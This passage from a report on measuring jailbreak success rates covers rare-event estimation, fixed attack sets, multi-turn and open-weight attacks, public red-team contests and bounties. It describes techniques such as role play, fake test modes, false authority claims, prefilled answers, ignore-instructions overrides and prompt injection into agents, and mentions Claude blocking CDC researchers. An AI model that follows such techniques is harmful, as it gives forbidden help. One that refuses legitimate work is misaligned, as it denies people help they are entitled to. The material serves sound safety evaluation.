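Yang and colleagues tested their method of estimating such low probabilities on events whose frequency they could establish independently, such as the appearance of certain words. The method changes the model's weights directly and, unlike that of Angell and colleagues, needs no examples of the rare event to start. It estimated probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Those events were much easier to define than harmful help, and the larger of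 the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

### What 10,000 answers revealed

Angell and colleagues also measured how much a single answer can hide. They sent 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak, first taking one answer made up of the model's most likely words and then sampling 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
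|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column probably overstates the danger. The team graded the answers with a StrongREJECT classifier, and false successes add up over 10,000 answers. In the audit of four open models, people mostly overruled this kind of judge. Some models did give harmful answers that a single try had missed, but the table doesn't show for how many requests. Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the judge would call an answer harmful. Angell and colleagues list the judge's errors among their limitations.

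Their results on rewording are harder to explain by accumulated false positives. Grok 3 wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Small changes in wording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

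The team checked the paraphrases by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers each for 100 of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% in their worst wording. The shares rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. The judge could be wrong about many of these answers, but it graded the same number for both wordings. The probability for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the underlying request.

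To allow for this, Angell and colleagues combined their estimates across many prompts, much as Jones and colleagues do. If a share *F* of prompts have a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. They estimated *F* from 30% of the paraphrases and accurately predicted the risk in the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the prompts in the 70% were probably very similar to prompts in the 30%. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

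### From test prompts to real users

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts people send after release. They suggest that developers could get closer to this by using past conversations or a small beta test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried using past conversations at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved.

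Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The predicted rate for that form of misbehaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the measured rate was 35. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, using older conversations would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts OpenAI had selected for difficulty. Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

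These results support drawing test prompts from real use, but they concern misbehaviour in general rather than jailbreaks specifically. Conversations with an older model also can't contain jailbreaks that people invent for the new one. The rule of three still limits what a direct count of failures can show, since it would take 100,000 conversations without a failure to put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.003%.

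*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a jailbreak per turn of conversation in a population where an adjustable share of users are attackers. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way. Someone has to supply the share of attackers, and the result holds only for the kinds of attack in the test.

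Outside testers without access to a model's weights can't use importance sampling as Angell and colleagues do. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare behaviour from prompts and answers alone. Their program generates random prompts, selects the fraction that produce the most extreme answers, looks for variations of those prompts that produce answers at least as extreme, and repeats the selection. If each of three steps selects one prompt in ten, the final group represents behaviour that about one in 1,000 random prompts would produce. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers.

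This method works well for length because an answer can be slightly too long. Jailbreaks are harder to study this way, because two refusals can look identical even if one prompt was much closer to success. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply to artificial prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

As with SABER, attackers who learn from refusals can succeed more often than these forecasts predict. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, drawing each prompt independently from the same source. Someone who keeps changing a prompt in promising directions may find the 1-in-100,000 prompt after far fewer than 100,000 tries. The paraphrases suggest that this search can be short, since 25 wordings were enough to turn some requests that almost never succeeded into ones that often did.

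Attackers can also share what they find. In the earlier example, the 1-in-100,000 prompt works 13% of the time. Once someone publishes it, other people can send it without searching, and each has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

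## Tests with fixed attack sets: how the rate varies by subject, conversation and model

Red teams can save jailbreaks that work and run the same set on every new model. If one model then fails more often than another, the gap cannot be due to a cleverer attacker or harder requests, because both models faced the same prompts. Franco's comparison of Fable 5.1 with the two older models lacked this advantage because the attacking model was different.

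Testing models with the same prompts also makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed 50 times against one model and 30 times against another. If each model had faced its own 1,000 attacks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. With shared attacks, the tester can look only at the prompts where the two models behaved differently. If all 30 attacks that succeeded against the second model also succeeded against the first, the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 2.9 points.

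The judge, the number of tries and the models' settings have to stay the same too. Even then, the result holds only for this set of attacks, and the models could rank differently on another.

### Subject area and choice of model

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, applies this design to chemical and biological weapons. The company takes its attacks from public contests, of the kind that Kahn described in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). For each subject, it has tested 54 models with single messages and longer conversations, and it reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. Three models released in November 2026 scored as follows:

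| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attacks on Neon succeeded about four times as often as attacks on Astra in chemistry, but only about twice as often in biology. Attacks on all three models succeeded more often in biology than in chemistry. The comparison between subjects is weaker than the one between models, because the requests differ between subjects and the biology attacks may be better.

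Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran a similar test for cybersecurity in September 2026 (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). It sent each of 1,849 human-written prompts to six models as a single message. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model graded the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two.

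Comparing these figures with Gray Swan's doesn't show that safeguards are weaker in cybersecurity than in biology, because the prompts and judges differ and the line between permitted and forbidden help is harder to draw in cybersecurity. For example, Scale rates a response that provides a working vulnerability scanner as medium severity if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target.

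Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, has tested the same models on different subjects. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models. The models worked as agents, which can run programs and use other tools, in a sandbox with no internet access. On average, they complied in about 15% of runs, with 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. Individual models ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, so the rate varied much more between models than between these two subjects. Arena did not follow up on refusals, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

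M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five runs on 68.3% of the requests. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance of compliance in each run, the share would have been about 95%, so compliance was concentrated on certain requests. The first step of a run also strongly predicted its outcome. Runs that began with the model using a tool ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% of those that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before finally refusing, which a judge reading only the final answer would miss.

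### Length of the conversation

An attacker can also lead up to a request gradually. In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering conversations around the models' restrictions, as Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but this is probably not the rate for biological weapons, because it matches the highest rate in a May report from Cisco that covered many subjects.

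In their May report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar rates for single prompts, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but their rates for conversations were 11.16% and 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 18.10% for single prompts and 73.35% for conversations. Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates for conversations than for single prompts, by 34.74 percentage points in the case of Nova Lite.

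Conversation length can't be the only cause of these differences. Cisco used the same software and prompt banks for every model, but each model faced 2,006 single prompts and only about 97 conversations, so the two tests can't have matched request for request. The conversations were also not strictly a fixed attack set, because the attacker could adapt to each model's answers. The roughly 470 attacks per model were not independent trials, because each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. A margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

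In the report, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, lowered the success rate of jailbreaks in conversation by 44.83 points. Anyone publishing a rate therefore needs to state the model's settings as well as its name.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, isolated the effect of the conversation more cleanly. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 scenarios of five messages each, which start with harmless questions and end with a harmful request. Each model received the last message twice, once after the other four and once on its own:

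| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | With history | Offensive content, last message alone | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
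| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On GPT-4o Mini, the last message about an illegal activity was almost 50 times as likely to work after the four earlier messages as on its own. The earlier messages made little difference on Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they lowered the success rate for offensive content on GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. These models are now old, but their results differ too much for any single multiplier to convert a rate for single messages into a rate for conversations.

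The results for offensive content need some caution because OpenAI may not have meant its models to refuse many of these requests. The last message asked for an article in the voice of someone defending an offensive view, supposedly to help the user understand it, and the five OpenAI models complied at least 71% of the time without any conversation history. The messages about illegal activities also gave a professional reason for asking, so even the version without history contained a pretext. Kumarappan and Mujoo chose both scripts after extensive trials of what worked, so the rates are higher than they would be with untested scripts.

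They suggest that safeguards should check the last message again on its own. On GPT-4o Mini this might bring the rate for illegal activities back to about 0.7%, but on GPT-5 the rate would still be 28.9%. This check would also miss an attacker who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. For this reason, Oathout and colleagues grade all the answers in a conversation together. A model that hands over a working tool in three harmless-looking pieces gets the same grade as one that supplies it in a single answer.

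### Open-weight models

The gap between open and closed models in Scale's test also appears in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 398 expert-written questions that a public chatbot should decline. The most cautious model refused nearly all of them, and the least cautious refused under 10%. The best open-weight model refused less than half.

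SecureBio asked these questions without jailbreaks, and refusing a plain question is no proof that a model can resist an attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism in tests by FAR.AI. It then failed almost completely against three attacks, as Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found in *Security Stress Test* (2026):

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
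|---|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim to special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | Also the system message, which holds standing instructions for the model |
| A fake safety check at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Also the opening words of the answer |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these were not the empty jailbreaks that the StrongREJECT rubric penalises. When rates are this close to 100%, ASR can no longer distinguish one weak model from another, but the cost of a jailbreak still can. FAR.AI uses that cost for the ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

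FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's official API, where DeepSeek could still add filters or block accounts. It can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded. A success rate for a hosted model may therefore be out of date within weeks, while one for a downloaded copy stays valid for as long as people use that copy.

### The cost of refusing too much

An assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December 2026 that accounts for this. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used. It includes harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects, such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. A model's score is a weighted mean of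 the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

The weights can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 99%. In a weighted average, B leads if refusals make up two thirds of the score (93.0 to 92.7), and A leads if they make up three quarters (94.3 to 92.3). But B gives harmful help ten times as often as A, whatever the weights. The combined score may suit a company choosing a model, but anyone who wants to know how often jailbreaks succeed needs the separate results.

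Scores also depend on how a test counts blocked messages. One of the four public tests is a version of FORTRESS, which Scale Labs publishes with separate scores for harm and over-refusal. When a provider's filter blocks a prompt before the model can respond, Scale Labs records a harm score of zero if the prompt was harmful, and does not count a refusal if it was harmless. A crude filter that blocked both kinds of prompt would therefore improve the provider's harm score without worsening its over-refusal score.

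Such a filter can still block legitimate users. According to Constantin, Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Oathout and colleagues note that the people asking about cybersecurity are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security questions are malicious, and that a stricter filter cuts the success rate among those from 10% to 5% but blocks another 1% of the harmless ones. It would prevent five harmful answers and block about 1,000 harmless questions. That could be worthwhile if the five answers were dangerous enough, but the attack success rate would not count the harmless questions blocked.

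Better safeguards can sometimes avoid the trade-off. SecureBio also asked 144 harmless biology questions, and most models answered nearly all of them. The lowest score was 75%, and the harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the dangerous questions rose by almost 30% over three months, after Google introduced API-level refusals, with no effect on the harmless questions.

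### From one model version to the next

The change to Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows that a rate can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. Over the same three months, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer of the dangerous questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. New models raise another problem because training involves chance.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports an experiment that measured this effect. The researchers started with 75 small models fresh from *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Three models had been trained on each of 25 collections of text, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the text. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each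 of the resulting 150 models, took 20 answers to each prompt, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. For any two models, they could then calculate the correlation between their failure rates across the prompts, corrected for sampling noise, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What two models had in common | Correlation | Best attack template was the same |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
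| The same text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Repeating the pretraining on the same text changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as using different text did. Even reruns with the same starting values and text order had a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny irregularities in the hardware's calculations can change how training proceeds.

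Rankings of attacks carried over poorly between models from different runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of cases on a model from another run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. Average strength carried over much better. The most successful 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was a strong attack that kept working after a change of version.

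The overall failure rate depended more on the text. Differences between collections accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, although all three estimates are imprecise. A comparison of two collections using one model from each would contradict the ranking based on all six models per collection 23.4% of the time.

This suggests that many of the old weak points are likely to remain when a developer changes only the safety training. But real updates usually change much more than the order of the examples, so 0.984 is probably close to an upper limit. After a new pretraining run, the old attacks may still give a rough idea of the overall rate, but the developer should search again for the most effective ones. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of update a new version number stands for.

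The largest models in the experiment had one billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants. The automated judge also greatly overstated how often the models failed to refuse. The size of the random differences therefore can't be applied to a model that fails 1.4% of the time. However, human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run shared more weak points.

Results from other models can still help with a first guess. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used results for 2,622 stored attacks on 79 models to try to predict how often attacks succeed on a model. They based each prediction on the model's answers to a few of the prompts and the full results of models that answered similarly. With five prompts, their best method was off by 10.8 percentage points on average. With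 50, a simpler version scored 0.94 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of models, where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect selection scores 1. This is useful for deciding which models to test first, but the 10.8-point error is more than twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

### What stored attacks leave out

Developers can train a model against known attacks. The model may then refuse a prompt in a fixed set because it was trained on something very similar, but still comply with a new one, so the attack success rate falls more than the model's actual vulnerability does. This can happen without any attempt to cheat. In the experiment on identically trained models, the public safety data included jailbreaks collected from the internet, and some of these were also test prompts, so the researchers had to remove them from the test.

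Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private for this reason and draws new attacks from its contests. Secrecy doesn't rule out the problem entirely, since a closed model's developer receives every prompt that testers send to its servers. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether each request deserved a refusal, as Chouldechova and colleagues did when they found the harmless requests in an older test set.

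A fixed attack set also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, or the adjustments a person would make after a refusal. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

Most of these tests use a programming interface, and the consumer app may behave differently. Conley and Chang state that their results do not describe finished products. An app's extra safeguards would tend to make jailbreaks succeed less often than the published rates suggest. An attacker who uses an app also usually can't write the system message or the start of the answer, so two of the three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not work there in the same form. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers.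 This is realistic for an attacker who downloads a model, but it understates the protection in a company's product that adds filters to the same model. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

Several of the testers also have a commercial interest in jailbreak testing. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and Scale does red teaming for AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so both gain customers when companies worry about jailbreaks. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and ranks some of those developers' models. Faisal reports that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, to draw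 up the list of risks behind its index. Cisco, Scale and Gray Swan supported that work.

These interests are more likely to affect which figure becomes the headline than to make the measurements wrong. Scale still published rates below 1% for the two best models it tested. Conley and Chang subtitled their report "How Frontier Closed Models Collapse Under Iterative Pressure", although the three Nova models did better in conversation than against single prompts.

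## Public contests: success per message and per participant

In a public contest, attackers can read a refusal, change their approach and try again, whereas a stored prompt stays the same however the model responds. The organiser lets almost anyone enter, sets the goals, hides the models' names and pays prizes for success.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 on its public platform, the Arena. Participants attacked 22 anonymised models in 44 scenarios. In one, they had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. New scenarios came out each week. An automated judge ruled on each claimed success, and participants could appeal to experts at government AI institutes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

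An earlier contest took place at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people had 50 minutes each to attack models from eight developers. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks, many of which were not jailbreaks, such as making the model get a calculation wrong. The judges accepted 2,702 successes, equal to 42% of submitted conversations, 15% of all conversations and 1.6% of all messages, including the models' replies. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that 76% of submissions for faulty maths succeeded, as did 45% of those for legal misinformation. It concludes that the chatbots were easy to lead into errors but rather hard to trick into breaking their rules, a difference that the overall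 rate doesn't show.

### Hazard Hunt, November 2026

Gray Swan held a much larger contest, Hazard Hunt, from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 *breaks*, the company's term for successful attacks, a success rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 participants (26%) achieved at least one break. Success per message ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

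These totals cover only this contest, which tested 26 models and ranked 24 of them. Gray Swan reports 8.5 million conversations and 147 models across all 19 Arena contests since September 2024.

Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average, and about three quarters of them never succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, the chance of failing 1,260 times in a row would be less than one in a trillion. The choice of model can't by itself explain why so many participants failed, because even at the hardest model's 0.3% success rate, 1,260 messages would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

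Part of the explanation is probably that most people sent far fewer messages than the average. At a success rate of 2.8% per message, 26% of people would succeed if everyone sent about 11 messages. If the people who never succeeded had sent 11 each, the other 1,179 would have averaged about 4,800, or 400 a day. That is a lot to type by hand but feasible for someone pasting variations of the same text.

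Skill also differs between participants. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes another contest with more than 200 players, where roughly a third solved every task and many solved very few. The Hazard Hunt totals alone don't distinguish skill from persistence, because a participant with no successful breaks may have given up after five messages or failed 2,000 times.

The 2.8% therefore mostly reflects the people who sent the most messages. It would be a poor forecast for a newcomer and is probably too low for the best participants. The 26% includes anyone who broke the easiest model even once. At that model's rate of 11.4% per message, a person sending 20 independent messages would have a 91% chance of doing so. The share of people who could break GPT-6.1 Terra may be much smaller.

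### Who enters and what they attack

According to Kahn, a lawyer from Melbourne performed best on the original Arena. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's chat channel, but Gray Swan's chief executive said fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

Money is one reason to enter. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a page about its weekly challenges, also promises a track record that leads to paid security work. One participant, whom Gray Swan credits with 924 unique breaks in the 2025 contest, now works for the company. The DEF CON winner, a Stanford student, said the attacks were fun.

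Contestants differ from real attackers in several ways. Gray Swan's published general rules for the Arena admitted only adults, excluded residents of several countries and banned automated tools. Participants also couldn't share jailbreaks until the company had awarded the prizes, whereas real attackers can copy one another at once. A contestant needs an answer that satisfies the judge, but the instructions in it don't have to work in practice. Contests also invite behaviour that could get an ordinary customer's account suspended.

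Prizes influence which models people attack. Gray Swan (2024) reports that its first contest drew 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena*, the first person to break a model on three harmful requests won $1,000, or $2,000 if the model was one of the last five left unbroken. The ten people who broke the most models each won another $1,000, with speed deciding ties. The quickest way to win most of these prizes was to start with the weakest models. Only the larger prizes for the last five gave people an extra reason to persist with the hardest ones.

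The 2025 contest also paid for the total number of successes, which rewards participants who find a weak model and keep attacking it. Concentrating messages this way can raise the overall success rate without any change in the models. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one model and 1% against another. The overall rate is 5.5% if both models receive the same number of messages, and 7.75% if three quarters of the messages go to the weaker model.

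Hiding the models' names prevents people from choosing targets by reputation, but they can still learn which models are easier to break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later Arena contest in which each participant saw a different set of invented names. Participants attacked by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. Most of the 13 models faced 130 to 160 people each, but the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received about 19,600 attempts and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, about 12,000. A success rate pooled across all attempts therefore gives the weakest model more weight than the strongest. Reporting a separate rate for each model avoids this problem, although the people attacking each model may still differ in skill.

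### One discovery, many successes

Someone who finds a working template can reuse it with a few words changed. In the largest family of near-identical attacks in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation. The family included 63 successful attacks from the set they examined, all from one person, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Three other families also came from one person each.

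The team removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, but still counted a template with one changed word as a new attack. How many near-duplicates to remove depends on what the count is for. A developer counting separate weaknesses might treat all 63 as one discovery. Each success matters when estimating how much harmful help an attacker could get, because real attackers would reuse the template too.

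Timing also matters because participants reuse attacks. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's o3 arrived late, when participants had already learned what worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Attacks would succeed less often against a model that left before anyone found a powerful template.

The large number of attempts can make the results look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The 95% interval would run from about 3.1% to 3.3% if the attempts were independent, but 464 people made them, an average of 585 each, and attempts by the same person tend to have similar results.

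Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same person. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. With 585 attempts each and a hypothetical ρ of 0.1, the design effect is about 59, which makes the interval nearly eight times as wide, from about 2.7% to 3.7%. It would be wider still if a few people made most of the attempts. Recruiting more people would narrow it much faster than getting more messages from the same ones.

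### Which techniques people choose

The two-hour class exercise by Giarrusso and colleagues shows which methods people choose when they have little time. The 48 students succeeded in 185 of their 1,364 conversations (13.6%). The researchers labelled the techniques in each one, and many conversations contained several:

| Family of technique | Share of conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role play and fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% |
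| Conflicting goals, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Overloading the model with complicated tasks | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Planting false premises or escalating gradually | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and disguised wording | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| False claims to special privileges | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| No technique | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Ready-made triggers from automated attacks | 3.7% | 23.5% |

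Role play was the most popular of the seven families, but its success rate was close to the average. The differences between families are too uncertain for a firm ranking. Even if every conversation is treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 5.5% to 15.3% for encoding and 12.6% to 23.0% for planted premises and escalation. But each student contributed about 28 conversations, so one talented student could noticeably raise the success rate of a favourite technique.

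The tasks differed in difficulty too. Attempts to get around an arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time, so any technique that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was. Some tasks, such as making the model invent facts, were not jailbreaks in the sense of getting forbidden help. Comparing techniques fairly would require assigning them to students and tasks at random, which would remove the free choice that makes a contest realistic.

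### Analysing results by participant

An organiser who records each person's attempts can calculate more than one average. In an imaginary contest with ten participants, nine send 100 messages each without success, and the tenth sends 9,100 and gets 280 breaks. The success rate per message is 2.8%, as in Hazard Hunt, while the share of people who succeed is 10% and the average of the ten personal success rates is 0.3%. Without the tenth participant, all three figures would be zero.

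The share of participants who succeed is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, but many participants leave before making that many. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. They use *survival analysis*, which counts each person only for as long as they take part.

Suppose 100 people attack a model. Ten succeed within ten messages, 60 give up at that point, and 30 continue. Of those 30, 15 succeed by their hundredth message and the rest stop there. In total, 25% of participants succeed. But 90% fail in the first stage and half of those who continue fail in the second, so the estimated chance of success within 100 messages is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. This estimate assumes that the people who gave up would have done as well as those who continued. If they were less skilled, the true figure would be lower.

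Testers could repeat this calculation for each model and plot the share of participants who break that model within 10, 100 or 1,000 messages. Separate curves for newcomers and experienced participants would be even more useful. Testers could estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of participants, with all their messages, and recalculating the curve each time.

The first Arena contest was designed with a measure of this kind. According to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, the contest was to end once a set number of people had broken every model. A model's ranking would then depend on how well it withstood many people, so a single prolific attacker could not decide it. Time is still an imperfect measure, because a larger crowd will usually find a break sooner. Kahn reports that participants broke some open models within minutes in that contest, while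 models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day.

### The case for contests

The main argument for contests is that contestants adapt, as real attackers do, and fixed tests can't. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, and a Gray Swan researcher in *Current State of AI Agent Security* both make this argument.

Contests also provide far more human effort than a laboratory can employ. Each member of a team of 50 would have to send 114,000 messages to match Hazard Hunt. The variety of people matters too, since a laboratory would be unlikely to recruit a lawyer with no background in security. In the 2025 contest, participants got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour at least once. Uneven effort and badly chosen prizes don't weaken that finding, because a single confirmed success proves that a failure is possible.

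Organisers can repeat contests as models and attacks change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Each round has new scenarios, and participants learn from earlier rounds, so a lower success rate in a later round doesn't necessarily mean the models have improved.

Successful attacks remain useful after a contest ends. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them on all 13 models. The 44 that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A few breaks of a robust model can therefore be more useful to a developer looking for serious weaknesses than thousands of breaks of an easy one. Paid bounties for universal jailbreaks are based on the same reasoning.

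## Expert red teams and bounties: the time and money a jailbreak takes

Expert testers who look for universal jailbreaks often report how long the search took instead of a success rate. Nearly every attempt fails until they find one and works afterwards, so a success rate would depend mainly on when they stopped testing. When the UK AI Security Institute finds a universal jailbreak, the forbidden answers it gets are almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. If a team sends 700 messages without success, finds a universal jailbreak and uses it successfully on ten requests, its success rate is 1.4%. If it uses the jailbreak successfully on 300 requests instead, the rate is 30%, although the safeguards are the same. The time or money spent on the first 700 messages is a better measure of the safeguards' strength.

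### A bounty for ten answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic. The safeguard tested consists of two classifiers, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

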